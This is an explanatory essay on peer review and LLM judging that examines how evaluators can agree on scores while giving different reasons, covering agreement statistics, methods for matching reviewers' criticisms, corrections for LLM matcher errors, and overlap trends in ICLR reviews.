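# Evaluators who agree on scores but give different reasons, in peer review and AI judging

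## What does it mean to agree on a score but not on the reasons?

Journals, conferences and funding agencies rely on peer review to decide what to publish or fund. Experts in a field read a piece of work, score it and write down their reasons. AI developers now use language models similarly, to score other models' answers. In both settings, two evaluators can give the same score but different reasons for it.

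Suppose two reviewers both recommend rejecting a paper about a new drug. Reviewer A writes that the trial had no control group, so the patients might have recovered anyway. Reviewer B has no complaint about the trial but writes that another laboratory published the same result two years ago. An editor who sees only the scores learns that both experts think the paper should not be published as it stands. That is enough to reject the paper, but the editor needs the reasons to write a useful rejection letter.

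Knowing the reasons helps the editor judge whether a revision could succeed. BioMed Central's *Making a decision*, a guide for journal editors, advises requesting a revision when some changes would probably make a manuscript acceptable, and rejecting it when nothing can fix its soundness or when the fix would amount to a new study. If the changes would take more than three months, the editor can reject the paper and invite the authors to resubmit. Reviewer A's objection could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on how hard rerunning the trial with a control group would be. No experiment will address Reviewer B's objection, but a sound paper that is not new enough for a selective journal may suit a less selective one, and BioMed Central offers authors a transfer in such cases.

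The reasons also show whom to ask next. A trial statistician can judge whether the missing control is fatal, while someone who knows the literature can check whether the earlier paper reported the same thing. It makes sense to check the earlier paper first, because if Reviewer B is right, authors who spend a year adding a control group will have a better paper that still isn't new. Hill warns in *Disagreements in peer review*, a blog post on how reviewers differ, that turning assessments into numbers early loses this kind of information.

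### How peer review and LLM judging work

Journal editors decide which papers to publish, with advice from reviewers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) does not require journals to follow reviewers' recommendations, favorable or not (*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*). Skipper (2021), in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, describes the process at *Nature*, where she is editor in chief. Staff editors screen each submission, usually send those that pass to two or three outside reviewers, and then weigh the arguments of reviewers and authors. The editors choose reviewers who can assess different aspects of the paper, so some difference in the reviewers' reasons is intended.

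The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, list quality, clarity, significance and originality as criteria. What the criteria require can depend on the kind of paper. A theory paper needs no experiments, for example, and a negative result has to be surprising. In 2026, after authors had answered their reviews, the reviewers discussed each paper with an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) explains that the area chairs' judgment about how to combine the reviews largely determines which papers are accepted. AISTATS, a smaller conference, asks reviewers to rate soundness, significance and novelty separately and to justify each rating.

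In grant review, reviewers also meet to discuss their scores. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a nine-point scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and its *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) tells reviewers to explain the basis for their scores. According to NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the assigned reviewers state their preliminary scores at the meeting and take a few minutes each to explain them before the rest of the panel joins the discussion. The assigned reviewers' final scores set a range, and any member who scores outside it must give a reason. The stated goal of the discussion is "clarity, not consensus." Applicants later receive the overall score, the written critiques and a summary of the discussion.

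An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an output or choose between two outputs, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three LLM judges to score legal reasoning that models produced under three setups, and all three judges ranked the setups in the same order. *DKL* (2026) used a model to filter question-and-answer pairs, rating them from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness and discarding every pair that scored below 10. One set shrank from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. The filter caught about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as badly formed.

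Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to one question, a practice that *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines. Judges also supply rewards in training, where a model writes several answers, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. Unlike an editor in peer review, who reads the reviewers' reasons before deciding, a filter or training procedure that takes only a number does not use any explanation the judge wrote.

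### Four combinations of score and reason

Two evaluators can give the same score or different scores, and either way their reasons can match or differ. If Reviewer B had also complained about the missing control, the two reviewers would have agreed on both the score and the reason. If B had noticed the missing control but called it a minor flaw and recommended acceptance, they would have shared a reason but disagreed on the score.

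*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined these combinations in a much simpler task, natural language inference. An annotator reads one sentence and decides whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral), then writes a short explanation. A trained coder sorted the explanations into eight categories. For instance, "absence of mention" means the text gives no information on the matter, and "inferential knowledge" means the annotator drew on background knowledge.

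All four combinations occur in a single item. Its first sentence describes an author who began with hunches about what goes wrong in managing agencies and what evidence would support or contradict those hunches. Its second sentence states that the hunches were unrealistic.

| | Same kind of reason | Different kinds of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Three annotators answered "neutral" because the text does not judge the hunches. | Two answered "contradiction," one because the text never calls the hunches unrealistic, the other because the author had evidence for them. |
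| Different labels | Two pointed to the text's silence. One answered "neutral" and the other "contradiction." | One answered "neutral" because the text is silent. Another answered "contradiction" because the author had evidence. |

Across two datasets, Hong and colleagues found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to give the same label, but annotators who agreed on a label often explained it in different ways. Even on items where all four annotators chose the same label, 24% of the pairs of explanations fell into different categories in one dataset and 38% in the other.

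Studies find more or less of this variation depending on how they sort the reasons. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used the dataset with the 62% figure but sorted the reasons into different categories, meant to explain why labels differ. It reported different reasons for the same label in only 16 of 122 items. Both studies concern one-line judgments about a pair of sentences, whereas a full research paper has far more to praise or fault.

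It also gives reviewers more room to disagree on the score. According to *DeepInstructor* (2026), among 112,001 pairs of reviewers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, only 33.9% gave a paper the same score and 46.3% were two points apart. So the top row of the table covers a minority of reviewer pairs at that conference.

### Noticing, believing and weighing

Two evaluators who give different reasons may have noticed different points, may disagree about whether a point is true, or may weigh the same point differently.

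Reviewers may give different reasons because they noticed different things. Reviewer A may not know about the earlier paper that Reviewer B has in mind. BioMed Central reminds editors that reviewers with different expertise may raise different issues. Lee (2012) argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that if an editor picks one reviewer for theory and another for statistics, their scores may differ without any disagreement about the same content, since each has evaluated a different part of the work. The same reasoning applies to equal scores, so a theorist and a statistician who both give a 4 have not confirmed each other's findings.

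*Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) treats a reviewer's silence about a paper's novelty as tacit approval and gives it a score of 0. That is a reasonable convention, but a reviewer who never thought about novelty would get the same 0 as one who considered it and was satisfied.

Two reviewers can notice the same point and still disagree about whether it is true. Shown the earlier drug study, Reviewer A might answer that it tested a different dose, so the new result is still new. Lee, drawing on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, argues that such disputes are to be expected because the definition of a criterion such as novelty does not settle how to apply it, so two experts who both value novelty can disagree about whether a paper has any. Fields also favor different kinds of novelty. Lee notes that medical researchers prefer trials in which a new therapy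 beats the standard one, whereas social and behavioral scientists prefer new effects to replications.

Finally, reviewers can accept all the same points and weigh them differently. A and B might agree that the drug trial lacks a control and that its result is partly known already, but A might consider the missing control a fatal flaw and B a minor one. In its guide, NIH asks the second and third reviewers of an application to tell the panel if they "weighted the factors differently," even when they found similar issues.

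An editor would handle the three cases differently. If one reviewer missed something, showing each reviewer the other's report may be enough. If they disagree about whether the result is new, someone should read the earlier paper closely. If they weigh the same points differently, more evidence may not help, because the decision depends on what the journal's editors want to publish.

A reviewer's written reasons may not be what produced the score. In the blog post *Peer Review and Rationalization*, a philosopher says that on the rare occasions when editors sent him the other reviewers' reports, he usually agreed with their verdicts but was rarely persuaded by their reasons. He suspects that many papers fail because they offer too little to the field, and that reviewers find this hard to explain, so they list faults that are easier to describe, such as a misread passage. His evidence is a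 handful of personal experiences, but if he is right, two reviewers whose written reasons differ may share an unwritten one. A rationale is faithful when it names what produced the score, and a reader usually cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

### Measuring agreement on scores

The raw count of how often two evaluators match can make their agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each rejects 80. They both reject 70, both accept 10, and split on the other 20, so they agree on 80% of the papers.

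Now suppose that neither had read anything and each had rejected papers at random, 80% of the time. Both would reject a given paper with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and both would accept it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. They would agree on 68% of the papers by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of chance-corrected agreement, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

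kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how often the reviewers reject papers. If each had rejected half the papers and they had still agreed on 80%, they would have agreed on 50% by chance and kappa would be 0.60. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) points out that kappa can fall close to 0 even when raters agree on 85% of cases, especially if the cases are very similar. It is therefore risky to compare the kappa of a journal that rejects nearly everything with that of a journal that does not.

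For numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the papers rather than from differences between reviewers or from error. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far disagreement among raters falls below the level expected if they had scored independently, and it works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, alpha for comprehensiveness scores was 0.41 among the three LLM judges and 0.09 among three human annotators. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, so the judges' consistency did not make them good substitutes for people.

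None of these calculations uses the reviewers' reasons. Kappa would be 0.375 if the reviewers named the same fault in each of the 70 papers they both rejected. It would also be 0.375 if one always named a missing control and the other always named a lack of novelty, because the formula uses only the counts of accepted and rejected papers. The intraclass correlation and alpha likewise use only scores.

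Researchers who test LLM judges often rely on the same statistics. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 model responses for a particular rule violation, and an LLM judge labeled the same responses. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people, and 0.76 among the people. This is good evidence for the judge's labels but not for its reasons, because a judge that flagged the same responses for the wrong reasons would also have a kappa of 0.71.

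*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of people and language models on 500 moral questions. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict at a kappa of about 0.85. On three of the five types of question, people and models also chose reasons from fixed lists, and the researchers compared these choices separately. Where people and models could pick several moral principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, their choices overlapped far less than one would expect from their verdicts.

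## How is agreement on reasons measured?

Machidon and colleagues could compare reasons easily because people and models picked them from fixed lists. Reviewers write in their own words, and a single paragraph may contain several criticisms and some praise. To compare two reviews, researchers split each into points, decide which points match and count the matches. Some then correct the count for errors in the matching.

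Comparing whole reviews is quicker than comparing the criticisms in them, but two reviews of one paper share much of their vocabulary whatever they criticize. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a study of conference and journal reviews, compared them both ways. Between 2026 and 2027, reviewers at ICLR began to share many more criticisms, while the similarity of their whole reviews hardly changed.

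### Splitting reviews into points

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into points by hand. They defined a point as one criticism of one aspect of the paper and followed the reviewers' own bullets, numbering and paragraph breaks. The median review had seven points.

Gusev had a language model split reviews into points and told it to treat a point as a problem the authors could answer with one fix or one reply. A cause and its consequence therefore count as one point, as when a reviewer writes that an assumption is too strong and that the resulting bound is too loose. A long bullet is split into several points only if its parts need different fixes.

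The two methods split the same reviews into points differently. On 218 reviews that Kim and colleagues had split by hand, Gusev's model found nearly all the points they had found, but listed about three more per review. Finer splitting can lower the measured overlap. For example, two reviewers might each write a paragraph about a paper's statistics in which both criticize the sample size, but one adds that error bars are missing and the other that the statistical test is wrong. The reviewers agree completely if each paragraph counts as one point about statistics, but share only half their points if each counts as two.

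Researchers also differ in how they handle praise. Kim and colleagues and Gusev counted only criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) also extracted strengths but left them out of the comparison, because reviewers often praise papers in terms too broad to match reliably. Omitting praise is a problem for studying equal scores. If two reviewers both give a paper an 8, one for its theory and the other for its experiments, a count of criticisms misses the reasons for the high score.

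### Deciding which points match

Kim and colleagues compared points by the part of the paper under criticism, the criticism itself and the evidence for it. They counted two points as a match when the part and the criticism agreed, whatever the evidence. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colors are hard to tell apart, they have criticized the same part of the paper for different reasons, so their points don't match. If both say that the error bars are missing, their points match even if they cite different sentences of the methods section as evidence. If they also cite the same sentence, one point is close to a paraphrase of the other.

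Measured agreement is much higher when two points only have to concern the same part of the paper than when they have to make the same criticism. In their data, 44% of one reviewer's points concerned a part of the paper that a second reviewer also criticized, but only 26% made a criticism that the second reviewer also made. For ICLR 2026, Gusev got 33.6% with the looser rule and 12.0% with the stricter one. Gusev's stricter rule treats complaints about two different missing comparisons as separate problems, though an editor might reasonably group both under "weak baselines."

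Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, compared reviews from a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. They matched reviewers' points using a strict rule, which required one point to restate the other, and a loose rule, which also allowed one to be broader or more specific. For example, the loose rule matched a complaint about testing only one task with a suggestion to add a particular second task. Under the strict rule, 11.9% of reviewers' points had a match in the other committee's reviews, compared with 34.3% under the loose rule.

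The better rule depends on what the reader wants to know. Authors planning new experiments need to know whether two reviewers want the same experiment. An editor looking for the weakest part of a paper can learn from two different complaints about the same part.

### Counting the matches

Suppose Reviewer A raises seven points about a paper, Reviewer B raises five, and they share one. These are ordinary numbers. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted reviewing, found an average of 5.6 weaknesses per review across 804 human reviews of conference papers. At least four measures of agreement are in use, and they give quite different results for this case.

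| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap coefficient | Shared points divided by the points in the shorter list | 1/5 = 20% |
| Coverage of A by B | Shared points divided by A's points | 1/7 = 14% |
| Jaccard index | Shared points divided by all distinct points | 1/(7 + 5 − 1) = 1/11 = 9% |
| Pair rate | Matching pairs divided by all pairs of one point from A and one from B | 1/(7 × 5) = 1/35 = 3% |

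Coverage depends on the direction of comparison. B covers 14% of A's points, while A covers 20% of B's. The overlap coefficient equals the higher of the two, so it reaches 100% whenever the longer list contains everything in the shorter one. This makes it unstable for short reviews, since a reviewer with a single complaint has an overlap of either 0% or 100% with anyone else.

The pair rate is easy to misread because it cannot get very high here. Even if A had raised all five of B's points, only 5 of the 35 pairs (14%) would match. A pair rate of 3% therefore does not mean the reviewers had almost nothing in common.

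Kim and colleagues report both 3.4% and 25.8% for the same human reviewers because the lower figure is a pair rate and the higher one is coverage. If two reviewers each made eight points and shared two, their pair rate would be 2 of 64 possible pairs, or 3%, and their coverage would be 2 of 8 points, or 25%.

Gusev's 12.0% is probably so much lower than 25.8% because of differences in the papers, the finer splitting and the matching rule. Gusev told the model to keep two points apart unless one fix would clearly answer both. The formula does not explain the gap, because Gusev used the overlap coefficient, which can't be lower than coverage if each point has at most one match, and so should have raised the figure. The figures of 3%, 12% and 26% do not contradict one another, but converting the 12% into either of the others would require going back to the reviews.

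### Correcting for matching errors

Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of points to compare, too many to label by hand, so they used a language model to identify matches. They tested it on 164 pairs they had labeled themselves. It recognized 61 of the 70 true matches, a sensitivity of 0.871, and rejected 91 of the 94 pairs that did not match, a specificity of 0.968.

Those error rates look small, but true matches are rare, so even a few false alarms can swamp them. The matches that a matcher reports are a mixture of true matches it found and non-matches it wrongly accepted:

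observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and estimates both error rates from a set of human-labeled answers.

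The matcher reported a match for 6.0% of pairs of human reviewers. The corrected rate is (0.060 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.839, or about 3.3%. (Kim and colleagues report 3.4%; the difference is rounding.) In 1,000 pairs, that would mean about 33 true matches, of which the matcher would find 29. It would also wrongly accept about 31 of the other 967 pairs, so more than half of its reported matches would be false. If it had reported matches for 21% of pairs, the correction would have barely changed the rate.

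The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few labels. The matcher wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 non-matching pairs. The corrected rate would have been 0.8% if it had wrongly accepted 5, and 5.7% if it had wrongly accepted only 1. Kim and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0 to 7.7%, so their data are consistent with anything from almost no shared criticism to more than twice their estimate.

They also had to assume that the matcher makes the same errors on human reviews as on AI reviews, because every pair in their test set included at least one point from an AI reviewer. The test set may have been unusually hard. In 29% of its non-matching pairs, both points concerned the same part of the paper, compared with about 9% of non-matching pairs from human reviewers. If the matcher's false matches are mostly pairs of this kind, it makes them less often on human reviews than on the test set,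 and the correction removes too much.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Nor can the formula recover missed defects when the observed rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM judge that checks the work of AI agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

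*Catching One in Five* also points out that the error rates must describe the same unit as the observed rate. Kim and colleagues give their matcher's error rates for pairs, but coverage is measured for points, and a point counts as covered if any of several comparisons produces a match. If the matcher wrongly accepts 3.2% of non-matching pairs and its errors are independent, a point with no true counterpart has about a 20% chance of a false match after seven comparisons. The corrected coverage of 25.8% is therefore probably less reliable than it looks.

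Gusev did not correct for errors but repeated the whole analysis with three other language models on 510 papers. Overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on the model. These similar results make the general level of overlap more credible, but models can share mistakes, and no person checked the models' matches. Gusev also tested whether a matcher might mistake similar style for similar content. When a model rewrote pairs of human reviews from an outline of their points, the overlap between them rose by only about one percentage point.

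### Generic complaints, long reviews and silence

Some complaints fit almost any paper. If two reviewers both ask for more experiments, they may agree about this paper, or they may make the same request in every review. Chance-corrected agreement deals with this problem for scores. Researchers can make a similar correction for reasons by measuring how often reviews of different papers give the same ones.

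Liu and colleagues compared the overlap between reviewers of the same paper with the overlap between reviewers of different papers, using lists of complaints at several levels of detail. When they sorted the checkable claims in NeurIPS reviews into 50 broad categories, 22.1% of a reviewer's claims fell into a category that another reviewer of the same paper also raised. For reviewers of different papers, the figure was 12.4%, so more than half of the apparent agreement was not specific to the paper. With 6,000 narrow categories, the figures fell to 2.0% and 0.1%. Narrow categories remove nearly all the accidental matches, but they also separate complaints that a reader would consider the same. The gap between the two figures was widest at 100 categories, at about 10 percentage points.

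Longer reviews overlap more by chance. Suppose a paper has 50 possible faults and reviewers pick among them at random. A reviewer who lists 11 would cover 22% of anyone else's points, and one who lists 36 would cover 72%, with no better judgment. Fichtl and colleagues found a median length of 11 for human reviews and 36 for reviews by GPT-5. To compare them fairly, they cut each review to the number of weaknesses an average human reviewer had raised for that paper, and averaged the coverage over every possible selection of that size. Most of GPT-5's advantage disappeared. The pair rate would not need this adjustment, because under random picking it stays at 1 in 50 regardless of review length.

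Finally, a reviewer who does not mention a fault may still agree that it exists, so an overlap of 20% between two reviewers' points does not mean that they disagree about the other 80%. A split vote does show disagreement, because each reviewer has to accept or reject the paper, but nobody asks reviewers to vote on each other's points. To find out whether they disagree about those points, someone would have to show each reviewer the other's points and ask.

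### Pairs with equal scores

These figures cover every pair of reviewers, whether or not they gave the same score. Measuring how often evaluators agree on a score for different reasons requires knowing the overlap between evaluators who gave the same score. Hong and colleagues reported something close to this for one-line judgments about pairs of sentences, but none of the studies of full reviews described here did.

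Kim and colleagues note that two reviews can reach similar scores while raising entirely different criticisms, but they did not measure how often this happens. Their sample was poorly suited to measuring it because 73 of the 82 papers came from *Nature Communications*, whose reviewers do not give numerical scores. In a sample of 30 papers from ICLR 2022, Liu and colleagues found that 62% of reviewer pairs gave equal scores on a scale with only six grades, but they did not separately report how much those pairs' reasons overlapped.

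The average overlap across all pairs of reviewers doesn't show how much overlap there is between reviewers who gave the same score. Suppose a third of the pairs at ICLR give equal scores, about the share that *DeepInstructor* found, and that the average overlap is 12%. Equal-score pairs might share 12% of their points, like the other pairs, or they might share 30% while the other pairs share 3%. They could share at most about 36%, and only if the other pairs had no points in common.

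The data for a direct answer already exist. Gusev has released the extracted points and their groupings, and ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, so a researcher could sort pairs of reviews by their difference in score and compare how much their points overlap. The comparison would have to account for the number of points in each review, because reviews with low scores tend to list more faults. In *PRAIB*, reviews of rejected papers listed 5.9 weaknesses on average and reviews of accepted papers 5.2. With Gusev's data, a researcher could compare only pairs with the same two counts, such as four points in one review and ten in the other.

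## How often do reviewers of the same paper raise the same points?

Most pairs of reviewers do not give a paper the same score. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, compared reviewers' recommendations for 7.2 million manuscripts published in its journals between 2019 and 2021. The reviewers made the same recommendation in the first round for 30% of them (Malički and Mehmani, 2024, *Structured peer review*). That is close to the third of reviewer pairs who gave equal scores at ICLR.

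Reviewers often make similar recommendations, however. Angela Dobele of RMIT University studied 231 submissions to journals, conferences and an edited book. She counted two reviewers as agreeing if their recommendations matched or nearly matched, as when one accepted the paper unchanged and the other asked for minor changes. Times Higher Education reported in *Reviewers aren't on same page a third of time* (2015) that 68% of pairs agreed by this looser measure.

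### Agreement on scores

Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, looked for a case in which reviewers ought to agree. They chose theoretical articles in *SciPost Physics*, an online journal that makes its reviews public, because a specialist can usually follow a whole theoretical physics paper, whereas a cell biology paper may combine results from several specialties. On a six-point scale, the two reviewers' ratings were equal or one point apart 86% of the time. Yet the intraclass correlations were only 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigor. This can happen if most ratings fall on a few neighboring grades, because two reviewers will then usually give similar ratings even when they disagree about which papers are better.

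Reviewers agreed about rigor hardly more than about originality, even though rigor might seem the least subjective of the three. A reviewer's ratings for significance and originality correlated at 0.63, which was higher than the correlation between different reviewers' ratings for originality. Original papers may be more significant, or reviewers may form one overall impression that influences every rating. In the second case, a rating for originality is weak evidence of what a reviewer thought about originality in particular.

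*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17.

Some studies found much more agreement. Thelwall and Hołyst list an intraclass correlation of 0.71 for nine judges of 36 health science reviews and a simple correlation of 0.83 for 141 manuscripts at *The Lancet*. Bornmann and colleagues found that studies covering more manuscripts tended to report less agreement, which is a reason to be cautious about such results. A small study needs high agreement to reach statistical significance, so researchers may have left small studies with low agreement unpublished. This may not explain every high figure, since a study of the journal *Stroke*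 that drew on up to 12,902 manuscripts found 0.55.

Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers for *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, a German medical journal, agreed substantially about which papers to accept but not about which to reject. It recommends using other chance-corrected measures instead of Cohen's kappa and questions the common view that peer review is unreliable.

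Intraclass correlations, like kappas, are hard to compare between journals. Thelwall and Hołyst point out that when an editor rejects the weakest submissions without review, reviewers are left with papers of similar quality, which lowers the correlation even if the reviewers are no less consistent.

### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS has twice tested whole committees, by sending the same papers through review two times. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers at random into two groups and gave both groups about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

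| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 61%, so kappa is 0.33. Most of the agreements were rejections, which are easy to agree on when a conference rejects three papers in four. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. This estimate is based on just over 40 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of 38% to 64%.

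They also analyzed the variation in individual reviewers' scores across the whole conference. After removing each reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, they found that about half of the remaining variation came from the paper and half from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. They suggest that reviewers' expertise or perspective may explain these differences of opinion.

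The program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment at a much larger conference. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that they again found that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a new committee.

High agreement would not show that reviewers had good reasons. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would still be wrong.

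### Agreement on criticisms

Fiske and Fogg (1990) examined the criticisms in 402 reviews of 153 papers and found that two reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common. *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?* cites this result as evidence of low agreement. Bedeian (2004) reports in *Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline* that Fiske and Fogg concluded the reviewers were making accurate and appropriate points about different topics, rather than disputing each other's points. Bedeian also quotes a former journal editor who found that he could predict almost nothing about the next review from reading one.

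Gusev has since counted shared criticisms on a much larger scale, in about 510,000 reviews of 157,000 papers. The reviews come from three machine learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML) and from journals in physics, medicine, biology and geoscience. Gusev used a language model to group matching points about each paper, giving it only the lists of points. On a sample, the model found 78% of the matches that at least two of three other models identified, and 84% of the matches it reported were among those.

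For ICLR, the results go back to 2020. The last column gives the overlap coefficient, averaged over papers.

| ICLR year | Points per review | Points shared by two reviews | New points in a third review | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.0 | 0.48 | 6.2 | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 7.7 | 0.48 | 6.8 | 9.2% |
| 2022 | 7.6 | 0.49 | 6.7 | 10.0% |
| 2023 | 7.1 | 0.49 | 6.2 | 10.8% |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 0.42 | 6.1 | 8.9% |
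| 2025 | 7.2 | 0.45 | 6.4 | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 12.0% |
| 2027 | 7.3 | 1.10 | 5.5 | 21.3% |

Until 2025, two ICLR reviews of the same paper shared less than half a criticism on average. A pair with any overlap shares at least one whole criticism, so most pairs must have shared none. Fiske and Fogg had found the same thing three decades earlier with a different method.

Overlap looks similar at other venues. At NeurIPS it stayed between 8% and 9% from 2021 to 2025, and journal averages ranged from about 8% to 13%. SciPost, which publishes the physics journal where two reviewers' ratings agreed moderately well, had an overlap of about 10%.

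The few criticisms that reviewers share are mostly specific to the paper. When Gusev compared reviews of different ICLR papers, overlap was only 0.1% to 0.2%, so the model was not simply matching stock complaints.

Reviewers overlap much more in the topics they discuss. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort the comments on 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers into 23 subcategories, such as the quality of the experiments or the clarity of the writing. On average, one reviewer covered 5.1 subcategories, and all of a paper's reviewers (at least three) together covered 9.2. Three people who each picked five subcategories at random would cover about 12 between them, so real reviewers tended to discuss the same few topics.

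Much of this convergence may have little to do with the particular paper, because reviewers of almost any machine learning paper comment on its experiments. Reviewers who all comment on the experiments may also be making different points about them. Deng and colleagues merged opinions about the same issue in a paper, which reduced 134,800 opinions to 115,900 groups, so at most 14% of the opinions repeated another one.

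### The rise in shared criticisms at ICLR

Gusev found that overlap between the points raised by reviewers of the same paper rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. Reviewers raised as many points as before, but the number of new points that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.1 to 5.5. The rise in overlap does not depend on how strictly points are matched, since it was also about ten percentage points when two points counted as a match just for concerning the same part of the paper.

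The comparison between 2026 and 2027 is fair because Gusev collected both sets of reviews early in the discussion period, eight to ten days after they became public. For earlier years, Gusev had the final versions, which reviewers could revise after discussion. Part of the smaller rise from 2025 to 2026 may therefore come from comparing final reviews with early ones.

Reviewers' use of language models is an obvious possible explanation, because reviewers who ask similar models for a paper's weaknesses may get similar lists. Gusev ran MELD, a program that detects text written or edited by a language model, on every review. The threshold was strict enough that MELD flagged only about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. It flagged 18% of ICLR reviews in 2025, 45% in 2026 and 63% in 2027.

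In 2027, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 27.5% on average, compared with 14.5% for two unflagged reviews. That difference could partly come from the papers, because a paper with one glaring flaw will draw the same complaint from every reviewer, whether or not they use a model. Gusev therefore compared flagged and unflagged pairs within the same paper, using papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The flagged pairs still overlapped more, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024 and 2025 and by 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027. A similar comparison across the five journal sources gave a difference of 5.4 points.

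Two checks make it less likely that the detector itself created this gap. MELD might give high scores to reviews that raise common criticisms, whether or not a model helped write them. If so, the same gap should appear in reviews written before ChatGPT existed. Gusev flagged the 45% of ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 with the highest MELD scores and found no such gap. In 2020 the high-scoring reviews overlapped less than the others. With a second detector, GigaCheck, flagged reviews also overlapped more than the others at all three conferences.

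Even so, the flags don't reliably show who used a model or how. MELD flagged all 5,000 reviews that models had written from scratch, but it also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. The two detectors also show different trends, since the share of ICLR reviews that GigaCheck flagged stayed near 16% from 2025 to 2027. Neither can detect a reviewer who rewords a chatbot's criticisms.

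That kind of hidden use might help explain why overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027. If overlap had risen by the same amount in all pairs, the total increase would have been 3.7 points rather than 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, but they are not an estimate of what language models caused, because reviewers who use models may differ from those who do not, even on the same paper. The papers may also have changed. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all ICLR criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, while requests for broader experiments and better statistics became more common.

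An experiment at ICML 2026 could help separate these explanations. Gusev notes that organizers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited use. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, while scores and decisions hardly changed. Comparing shared criticisms under the two policies would show whether permission to use a model makes reviewers' reasons more alike. The public records do not show which policy applied to each review, so only someone with the organizers' data could make the comparison.

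### Silence and contradiction

When two reviewers raise different points, usually neither mentions the other's. This is different from contradicting each other, as when one reviewer calls a method new and the other says it is well known.

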